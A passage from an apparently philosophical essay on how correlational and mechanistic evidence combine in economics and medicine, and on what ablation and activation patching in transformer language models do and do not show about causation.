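The first assumption is often the hardest to defend, because a cause may affect its outcome by several routes. Claveau (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Economics*, discusses laws that make it difficult or expensive to dismiss workers. Firms under stricter laws lay off fewer people, which should reduce unemployment. But they also hire fewer, because new workers may be expensive to dismiss later, so the unemployed take longer to find work.

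The two effects can cancel. If 5% of the labour force lose their jobs each month and take a month on average to find another, the unemployment rate is steady at 5%. Suppose a strict law halves the monthly losses to 2.5% but doubles the average search to two months. The rate is then 2.5% × 2, which is still 5%. The law has changed how often workers lose their jobs and how long they stay out of work without changing the unemployment rate.

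An economist who had studied only the law's effect on layoffs would expect it to reduce unemployment, and one who had studied only its effect on hiring would expect the opposite. Studying both would not be enough without good estimates of the size of each effect. For example, if the time it takes to find a job rose to 1.8 months instead of two, unemployment would fall to 4.5%. The direct way to find out whether the effects cancel is to compare unemployment under strict and lenient laws.

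Economists have made such comparisons across countries, and Claveau reports that they rarely find an effect significantly different from zero. He thinks this and the studies of firms establish that strict laws make no difference to unemployment on average. The evidence better supports the slightly weaker claim that any overall effect is small, because a comparison of a few dozen countries could easily miss a modest effect, and it would be a coincidence if the two effects cancelled exactly.

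A chain of evidence can also fail because one of its links is only a correlation. People with a high ratio of HDL to LDL cholesterol have much less heart disease than others, and a drug called dalcetrapib raises HDL. Clarke and colleagues recount that one trial also found that the drug slightly reduced the fatty deposits in patients' arteries. But in May 2012 the investigators stopped a large trial because patients on the drug were doing no better than patients on a placebo. It is still unclear why the drug didn't help. HDL may be a sign of low risk that does nothing to reduce the risk. If so, the drug raised HDL, as the early trials found, without preventing heart disease, and there was no benefit for a second path to cancel.

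### Errors of different kinds

These examples suggest that it is useful to have both sorts of evidence because they tend to go wrong in different ways. Claveau contrasts two strategies economists use to study unemployment. One is to compare countries while holding measured confounders fixed. The other is to follow the paths by which a policy takes effect, and he identifies this second strategy with Pearl's front-door method. The first strategy fails if economists haven't measured a confounder, and the second fails if they have missed a path.

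Take the claim that higher unemployment benefits increase unemployment. Countries with higher benefits tend to have more unemployment, but that might be because governments raise benefits when many voters are out of work. Studies of individuals find that people on higher benefits stay unemployed longer. A government's reaction to the national unemployment rate would not explain that, particularly if the benefits were assigned at random.

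But studies of individuals have weaknesses of their own. They may leave out unemployed people who don't qualify for benefits. Such people might look harder for work when benefits are high, because having a job would entitle them to benefits if they lost it. A study of a few hundred people also can't show what happens when a policy applies to everyone, since helping one person find work may just mean that someone else doesn't get the job. And the results may not hold in other countries.

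Both strategies indicate that higher benefits increase unemployment, though the studies of individuals usually imply a smaller effect. Claveau calls this "evidential variety". Two methods that agree are more convincing than one if the main reason to distrust the first doesn't apply to the second. On this view, economists look for evidence of mechanisms as a further check on their conclusions, not because causal claims require a special ingredient. As Claveau argued in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (2012), someone who thinks that causation is just difference-making can therefore make sense of the practice.

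The benefit of independence can be calculated in simple cases. Claveau examines a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which nobody is sure whether an instrument works. Suppose a hypothesis is initially as likely to be true as false. An instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case its readings are always correct. If it is unreliable, it has a 20% chance of giving a positive reading whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of the hypothesis then changes as follows:

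- One positive reading raises it to 69%.
- Positive readings from two separate instruments raise it to 84%.
- Two positive readings from the same instrument leave it at 69% if an unreliable instrument always repeats its first reading.
- Two positive readings from the same instrument raise it to 88% if the readings of an unreliable instrument vary at random.

The last figure is surprising because it means that using one instrument is better than using two. This happens because random readings from the instrument would probably not both have been positive, so their agreement is evidence that it works. Claveau replies that errors in science are more often systematic. A comparison of countries that leaves out an important confounder will give much the same wrong answer when someone repeats it. If errors are systematic, two fully independent sources are better than two that share all their faults,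 as one would expect. But he also proves that between these extremes, making the sources more independent does not always make their agreement more convincing.

If variety of evidence is all that matters, evidence of mechanisms is not essential. Two comparisons of countries could also provide variety, as long as they were subject to different confounders. Shan and Williamson maintain instead that establishing a cause requires both evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism.

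The tar example shows that evidence about intermediate steps can add more than variety. Measuring tar supplied the missing part of a single calculation, and the result contradicted the raw comparison. It was not a second, independent test of whether smoking causes cancer, whereas the navigator's two methods each give a position. But the example doesn't show that Shan and Williamson's combination is always necessary, because a good randomised trial would have given the same answer as the front-door formula without anyone measuring tar.

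### A cause accepted without a correlation?

If variety is helpful but not essential, scientists should sometimes be able to establish a cause with only one kind of evidence. Claveau thinks economists did so when they accepted that stricter rules for people on unemployment benefit reduce unemployment, although they had no measure of strictness that was comparable across countries.

He considers one possible substitute, the amount that many countries report spending on programmes to get people into work. This includes the cost of monitoring claimants, but it also covers training and subsidised jobs, so a country can spend a lot without being strict. The economists Andrea Bassanini and Romain Duval separated out spending on public employment services, which is a somewhat better measure, and related it to unemployment in three versions of their analysis. It is hard to call the results evidence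 of a correlation, because more spending went with significantly lower unemployment in one version, significantly higher unemployment in another, and neither in the third.

Shan and Williamson have two replies. The first, discussed in the previous section, is that there was evidence of a correlation within individual countries, but the studies they cite did not measure the unemployment rate. The second is that economists had not established the general claim. At best, economists had shown that a mechanism exists in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and they would have needed more evidence to extend the conclusion to other countries.

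This second reply is better, but it shows that the two sides mean different things by "establish". For Claveau, a claim is established when the relevant specialists accept it as true, which he explicitly distinguishes from the claim being justified. Shan and Williamson are mainly concerned with how people *ought* to assess causal claims, so they can agree that economists accepted the claim without a correlation but say the economists were too hasty. Claveau's case is a good objection to the thesis as a description of what scientists do, but to refute it as advice, he would also need to show that the economists were right to be confident.

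There is some reason to doubt that they were, because studies of individual claimants would not show whether stricter rules only change who gets the available jobs. Claveau himself expects economists to test the claim against national unemployment rates once someone produces a good measure of strictness.

### Other times and places

Evidence about intermediate steps can also help when nobody doubts a study's result, because people usually want to know what will happen later or somewhere else. Clarke and colleagues describe an early randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in patients with tuberculosis, which Britain's Medical Research Council began in 1947. All 107 patients had bed rest, and 55 of them also received streptomycin. After six months, 28 of those 55 had improved considerably, compared with 4 of the other 52. Four patients in the streptomycin group had died, compared with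 14 in the other.

Despite these results, the researchers were cautious about recommending the drug because they knew it took months to work, which might give the bacteria time to evolve resistance. So they also tested bacteria from the patients, and found that by the end of the second month 63% of those tested in the streptomycin group had resistant strains. Their worry was justified, because five years later 58% of the streptomycin group had died, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

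The tests also suggested a remedy. In a second trial, the researchers gave some patients streptomycin with another drug, PAS, which they hoped would kill the few resistant bacteria before they could multiply. Among patients who still had detectable bacteria after six months, 89% of those on both drugs had strains that were fully sensitive to streptomycin, compared with 21% of those on streptomycin alone.

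Clarke and colleagues conclude that relying on the first trial alone would have been a serious mistake. That is true of the six-month results, but following the same patients for five years revealed the problem without any tests for resistance. The tests still mattered a great deal for people with tuberculosis, because they gave researchers a warning several years earlier and an idea of what to do about it.

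Evidence about steps is useful in much the same way when people want to copy a policy. A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu improved children's nutrition, partly by teaching mothers what to feed them. A similar programme in Bangladesh largely failed. According to Clarke and colleagues, this was because the children's paternal grandmothers did the shopping and prepared the meals there. No trial in Tamil Nadu, however large, could have revealed this. But someone who knew that the programme worked partly by teaching whoever fed the children could have checked who that was in Bangladesh.

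But there are other ways to find out whether a policy will work elsewhere. Marchionni and Reijula imagine testing a policy in many different settings and finding that it always works. That would be good reason to expect it to work in the next setting, even if nobody knew why. They also point out that many details of a mechanism are irrelevant. If people save more because they take the default rate as a recommendation, it makes no difference which bank holds their money. Evidence about a step is useful for predicting whether a policy will work elsewhere if it helps people judge when the overall effect would change.

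### Ranking the evidence

To rank the evidence that guides medicine, Clarke and colleagues propose two grading procedures, one for evidence of correlation and one for evidence of mechanisms, each of which takes account of the other. For example, evidence that bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic is a reason to give a six-month trial of it a lower grade. Conversely, a trial that finds no overall benefit is a reason to doubt that a well-understood mechanism is the only one at work.

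Clarke and colleagues propose grading evidence of a mechanism by how well it supports each of the mechanism's features, meaning its entities, activities and organisation. The evidence is better if several methods have detected a feature and several research groups have confirmed it. They add that reviewers should use common sense, and not fault a newly announced discovery because only one group has confirmed it, or fault researchers for using only one technique if no other exists. They call these criteria a very preliminary attempt.

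These criteria are sensible, but they would apply equally well to trials. They reward independent methods and researchers, which is evidential variety again. They also grade the features of a mechanism one at a time, although the whole mechanism may be much less certain than any of its links. Suppose a mechanism has five links, each with an independent 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and even then another path might cancel their effect. A grading scheme therefore has to assess the mechanism as a whole as well as its parts.

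Marchionni and Reijula, who would leave mechanistic evidence out of rankings of methods, distinguish two tasks that reviewers face. When reviewers combine several studies of the same causal relation, it makes sense to rank the studies and average their results. Reviewers also have to fit together studies of different relations. It would be absurd to average a trial showing that dalcetrapib raises HDL with a study relating HDL to heart attacks. Marchionni and Reijula recommend drawing a diagram of the causal paths to show which link each study concerns and which links nobody has studied. Such a diagram seems a better starting point than a second hierarchy, though reviewers would still need to judge how good each study is.

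Many doctors remain wary of giving mechanisms more weight because of cases like those Howick has collected, including drugs that steadied patients' heartbeats but increased mortality. Howick also thinks drug companies would welcome a greater role for mechanisms because it would help them avoid the trials that slow the approval of new drugs.

Something like this may have happened with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Jones and colleagues cite Sung and Holman, who observe that American regulators gave the drug accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence, which seems to have been weak. The manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

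Jones and colleagues defend mechanistic studies against the charge that they are especially prone to bias. They argue that ranking these studies below randomised trials in a list of designs is a category error, because a mechanistic study can itself be a randomised trial. Reviewers can check such a trial for bias with the same tools they use for any other. Some other designs, such as computer models of people's behaviour, need new tools. Reviewers of these models might ask whether the modellers justify their simplifications and whether small changes to the model would alter the results.

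Another worry is that considering more kinds of evidence requires more judgement, which gives reviewers more chances to reach the conclusion they want. It is easier to manipulate a verdict on whether the evidence as a whole is convincing than a rule such as "approve a drug after two positive trials". Jones and colleagues reply that reviewers can follow strict procedures, like those of the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and that having to consider all the relevant studies makes it harder to pick out the convenient ones. They would also set a higher standard than usual, requiring reviewers to call a treatment effective only if they are confident that further research won't undermine that conclusion.

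Strict procedures would help, but a requirement to consider every relevant study still depends on reviewers judging relevance well. There are usually many possible steps between a drug and its effect, and a reviewer who wants a particular answer could choose to investigate the steps most likely to support it. Choosing the steps before looking at the results would be safer.

Jones and colleagues' defence also contains a tension. They say that mechanistic studies can have the same designs as association studies, but also that the two are prone to different and independent biases, partly because mechanistic studies use a wider range of designs. The second claim may be true on average, but it can't be true of two randomised trials that differ only in what they measure. Suppose a company tests a drug's effect on cholesterol in one trial and its effect on heart attacks in another, and loses track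 of many patients in both. Measuring cholesterol may reveal how the drug works, but it won't correct any bias caused by the missing patients.

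## What ablation and activation patching measure in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computation, and researchers can read and overwrite every number in it. This lets them change a single step between a cause and its effect, which medical researchers can rarely do in a living patient.

Most of this research concerns language models, networks that calculate how likely each possible next word in a text is. (Strictly, they work with tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and then a set of neurons processes the numbers at each word. The layer adds its results to the lists it received, so later layers can use the results of all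 earlier ones. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A word whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer's output. Its activation is the number or numbers it produces on a given input. Researchers can run a network on some text, run it again on the same text with one activation changed, and compare the results. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can compare a single patient with and without a treatment in this way.

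### Ablation

The simplest way to find out whether a component makes a difference is to remove its contribution, which researchers call ablation. In zero ablation, they set the component's activation to zero and let the rest of the network run as usual. If a model that normally completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" no longer does so, the component made a difference to that answer.

Setting a component to zero can mislead because zero may be far from its normal values. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, and later layers work properly only if it is near 10. Setting it to zero could ruin the output even if the difference between 9 and 11 has no effect. Mean ablation would set it to its average over many inputs, about 10, which removes the variation between inputs and keeps what is constant.

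An average activation can also be unrealistic. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations, plotted against each other, always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, which no input produces. Resample ablation avoids this by giving the component an activation that it had on another input.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers choose the other input carefully, so that it differs from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One of them, say the first, is the clean prompt and the other is the corrupted prompt. The procedure is then:

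1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the model on one of the prompts again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the other prompt. The model recalculates everything that comes after it.
4. See how the output has changed, and repeat for other components.

Step 3 can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it brings back the answer "Rome". Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether "Rome" disappears.

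Which components patching can find depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts above are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that only detects that the text is in English has much the same activation in both, and swapping those activations doesn't change the output. Patching with activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out components that respond to the language. A component can therefore be essential to the answer even if patching it has no effect in a particular experiment.

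An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. Suppose head A affects the output both directly and through head B. Patching A measures the combined effect of both routes. In path patching, researchers pass A's new activation along only one route, such as the one to B, while everything else that takes input from A gets the original activation. They can then tell how much of A's effect goes through B.

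### The patching score and indirect effects

To measure how much a patch changes the output, researchers often use the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as a fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

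If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after denoising a head, the score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. In noising, the same formula gives 1 if the patch left the logit difference unchanged and 0 if it lowered it as much as corrupting the whole prompt.

A patch that disrupted the model so badly that the model no longer favoured either city would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5, which could be mistaken for restoring half of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

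The score has a counterpart in medical statistics. Pearl described a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference it makes to patients' health. Its indirect effect is how much their health would change if they didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

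Vig and colleagues applied this idea to language models, with the prompt in place of the drug and a component in place of the aspirin. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this rise is the total effect. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they would leave "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the activation it has for "man", and measure how far the ratio rises. This is denoising, with "man" as the clean prompt, and the patching score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

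### Two components

Noising and denoising the same component can give opposite results. For example, a tiny network might have an input of 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output depends on both.

Suppose first that the output is the larger of A and B. It is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting A in the clean run has no effect, because B is still 1 and keeps the output at 1. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, which is the full difference between the two runs.

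Now suppose the output is the smaller of the two. Corrupting A in the clean run brings the output down to 0, but restoring A in the corrupted run achieves nothing because B is still 0. If the output is the average of A and B, the tests agree:

| Output | Loss from corrupting A in the clean run | Gain from restoring A in the corrupted run | Loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger of A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
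| smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| average of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising tests whether a component is necessary for the output and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. But noising tests necessity only given that the rest of the network is clean, and denoising tests sufficiency only given that the rest is corrupted. Any claim about a component's importance must therefore specify the state of the rest of the network.

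A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an output when it is only part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Someone who relied on denoising would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

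In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections. They infer that connections only noising detects work like the smaller-of-two case, and those only denoising detects work like the larger-of-two case. They also observe that most automated methods rely on noising, which misses redundant parts. Some newer work routinely tests both directions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for instance, measures removal and recovery on the same set of heads.

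### A circuit for names

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a given task. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. The corrupted prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice.

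Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found that only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of these, which they named Name Movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They then looked for heads that affect where the Name Movers attend, and found four that steer them away from the repeated name, "John". By patching again, they found heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that consistently push the model towards the wrong name.

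Besides patching, "Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether Name Mover heads copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also used the circuit to find a way to fool the model. If the model finds the right name, "Mary", by ruling out the repeated name, "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, whereas an extra sentence about John did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

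The circuit did less well when tested for missing parts. If it included everything the model uses, then ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model should have much the same effect on both. This held for heads chosen at random and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads that gave the worst mismatch, they found some for which the circuit's logit difference and the model's were 3.09 apart. That gap is almost as large as the model's logit difference in favor of the right name before any ablation.

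Most surprisingly, when they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called eight of these heads Backup Name Movers and suspected that dropout had produced them. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

### Missed causes

Mueller attributes such cases to how researchers define a cause. They count a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it, and this test fails when another component would have done the same job. Backup heads resemble Billy, who throws his rock only if Suzy doesn't throw hers. Ablating a backup head while the Name Movers are working has little effect, so a researcher who tests one head at a time will probably overlook it. Ablation also makes the Name Movers look less important than they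 are, because the backup heads take over. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. A head that raised a logit by 10 would then appear to raise it by only 3.

Researchers can find backups by ablating the heads already found and searching again. It is harder to find two components that do the same job at the same time, as in the larger-of-two example, because neither shows up and researchers have no clue where to look. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of this in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. But Mueller thinks the possibility should worry researchers because the errors would be systematic. If models carry out some kinds of task with more redundancy than others, patching will keep missing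 the components behind the more redundant tasks.

Redundancy also means that a task may have no single circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find circuits in five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, producing 75 circuits.

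The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't establish that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, because connections found with one frequency band generally also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and that small differences in the input affect which set it finds. They also trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same method detected the difference, so it can detect at least some differences in mechanism.

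The results also depended on the testing method. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Interactions

The last column of the table above, loss minus gain, is what statisticians call an interaction. It measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of everything else. If Y(r, m) is the output when the rest of the network is in state r and the component is in state m, then

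interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that noising measures the component's separate effect plus this interaction, while denoising measures only the separate effect. Both are indirect effects, and researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" for either.

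The interaction is often large. Restoring one of GPT-2 small's Name Movers in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29. For the heads that detect repeated names, corruption has the larger effect. Restoring one of them does almost nothing, because the heads that would use its output are still corrupted.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in several models by each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the task with names, the figure was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Two researchers studying the same model and task could therefore produce almost unrelated lists of important heads if one used noising and the other used denoising.

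Interactions shrink when the two prompts are more alike, and vanish if later layers add the component's effect to everything else's. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, agreement in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. This is only a partial solution, because a name still occurs twice in the swapped prompt. Some of the heads that detect repetition then dropped out of the top 26, although they help the model find the answer.

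Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is working and subtract about 1.08 when it is corrupted, so whether they help or hurt depends on the state of the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the match between a circuit and the full model on a single prompt can alternately improve and worsen as researchers add to the circuit.

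Four of the eight backup heads had closely resembled Name Movers, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so they don't seem to be compensating for them. Another backup head fits the original description, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are corrupted. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues identified backups by their direct effect on the logits and used average activations for their ablations.

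Testing heads in combination is the obvious remedy, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Testing pairs may also not be enough. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network with a known structure and had a system learn about it from interventions on single units and pairs. The system identified redundant pairs well, but not pairs of units that mattered mainly in combination.

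Artificial test cases are also an unreliable way to judge patching. Researchers often check their methods on networks compiled from short computer programs, because they already know the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks, which makes those 99 much easier to analyse than real language models.

### Activations that the network would never produce

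An ablation can satisfy all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention and still reveal little about how the network normally works, because it may put the network in a state that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching can do this too, even though every patched value comes from a real run, because values from different runs can form a combination that no input produces. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted against each other, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the second neuron's value from the second input into the run on the first input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin.

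Grant and colleagues found such departures from natural activations with three common methods of intervening on networks. The departures are harmless if later layers respond as they would to a natural activation, but they can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of three units add up to more than zero. On natural inputs, the third unit is never active. Researchers who want to know how the network recognises class A might take an input from class B and add the average difference between the two classes to its activations. The network then switches its answer to A, but for one of the two kinds of B input, it does so only because the third unit has become active. Researchers who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that they had found how the network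 recognises class A.

Something similar may happen in real models. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by replacing a key word with a similar one and by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the word. One head in GPT-2 small helps the model by detecting repeated names, but it appeared to do harm when they used noise. In a study of how a larger model recalls facts, noise made certain layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, though they call their evidence tentative, and they recommend replacing words. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats sensitivity to the corruption method and error from testing too few prompts as distinct sources of instability in circuits.

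### Effects that do not carry through

The other problem Mueller raises is that effects in a network need not be transitive. A may affect B, and B may affect the output, even though A does not, as with the walker who ducks the boulder. This can happen if A activates both B and something that cancels B's effect.

Researchers therefore can't conclude that a component matters to the output just because a chain of connections leads from it to the output. They also can't safely discard every component that has no effect on the output, because some of these may explain how an important component works.

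Mueller shows this with a small model that continues numbered lists. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for the task made up of features, patterns of activation that people can often interpret. One feature in a late layer responded to ordered items, but the circuit had no connections leading into it and so didn't show what activated it. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what caused that feature's activation instead of the model's answer. This revealed a chain of earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. It also showed that the late feature responds mainly to numbers, not to ordered lists in general.

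The search also found features that respond to numbered citations in square brackets, which happened to be common in the test data. Keeping every local effect would soon make a circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and using more varied text to exclude the accidental ones.

An effect carries through from A to B to the output if B affects the output, A can put B into any of its possible states, and every route from A to the output goes through B. B is then a bottleneck. The complete set of numbers that one layer passes to the next is a bottleneck, but it is too big to interpret. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons or heads, since there are usually many routes around any one of them.

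## How far ablation and patching results are statistical evidence

Ablation and patching are interventions, so their results are evidence of difference-making. Whether they are also statistical evidence depends on what "statistical" means. Some people use the word for evidence from correlations observed without intervening. Others use it for evidence about a population rather than a single case, or for any result that could have differed with other data or another method. A randomised drug trial involves an intervention, but it is also statistical because it measures many patients and its result partly depends on who took part. An ablation experiment can be statistical in the same way, but it doesn't have to be.

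### Probing and ablation

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide methods for studying the inside of a network into those that observe it and those that intervene on it. Probing is an observational method. Researchers record a network's activations on many sentences and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new sentences, the activations correlate with it.

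This correlation can mislead in familiar ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the probe may have learned to detect something else, such as how common a word is, which correlates with its part of speech. Or the network may contain the information without using it, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't affect it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of a model's last layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time on questions the model had got wrong.

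Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied both to networks that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, a probe could decode the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little information about the count. Patching therefore showed that the middle layers affected the answer, but not what information they carried.

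Researchers can also use a probe to decide where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features and compared those a probe relied on with those the model relied on. Ablating features that both relied on changed the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe used. The probe provided statistical evidence about where to intervene, and ablation showed which of its features affected the output.

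### One prompt and many

A network with fixed weights calculates the same logits every time it runs on the same text. (Chatbots give varying answers because they pick each word at random, using probabilities computed from the logits.) Comparing a run with a patch to a run without it therefore gives the patch's exact effect on the logits for that prompt. Nobody can observe the corresponding quantity for a patient, Cartwright's β(u). The comparison is evidence of difference-making from a single case, and repeating it on the same prompt would add no information.

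There are small exceptions. If researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise, the result depends on which random numbers they drew. In mean ablation, it depends on which inputs they averaged over.

Results for a fixed list of prompts can be exact too. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of patching, tests each method on the same 50 failures of a model. It reports no error bars because its results are "exact scores on this evaluation set". The scores are exact for those 50 failures, but most readers will want to know how a method would do on others. If a method fixed 30 of 50 failures drawn at random from a larger set, its success rate on the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

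Claims about a task are usually claims about such a larger set. If S(x) is the exact effect of patching a connection on prompt x, the connection's average effect on the task is

μ = E[S(x)],

where the average runs over all the prompts that belong to the task. Researchers estimate μ from a sample of n prompts. If S(x) has standard deviation σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√n.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* calculated S(x) exactly for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. The paper calls this high variability, and the effect on one prompt is indeed a poor predictor of the effect on another. But with 100 prompts, the standard error would be only 5% of the mean, so variation between prompts doesn't by itself make the average unreliable.

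*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this. It estimated patching effects from 100 pairs of prompts and measured their uncertainty by bootstrapping (recalculating a result on many random resamples of the same data). Doubling the sample from the 50 pairs used in an earlier version typically changed the largest effect by only 0.01. Of 119 comparisons, 5 differed significantly, and about 6 would have done so by chance. However, the averages apply only to pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, because the researchers excluded the rest.

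An average can also combine prompts that the model handles differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for individual sentences in the task with names and found that the circuits formed distinct clusters according to sentence structure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a similar result for subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. GPT-2 small's circuits for 1,000 such prompts fell into two groups with almost no connections in common. A circuit averaged over both groups may not describe how the model handles either.

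The same paper argues that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another. This is a real worry, but the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a lack of overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that they work differently.

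### How much circuits vary

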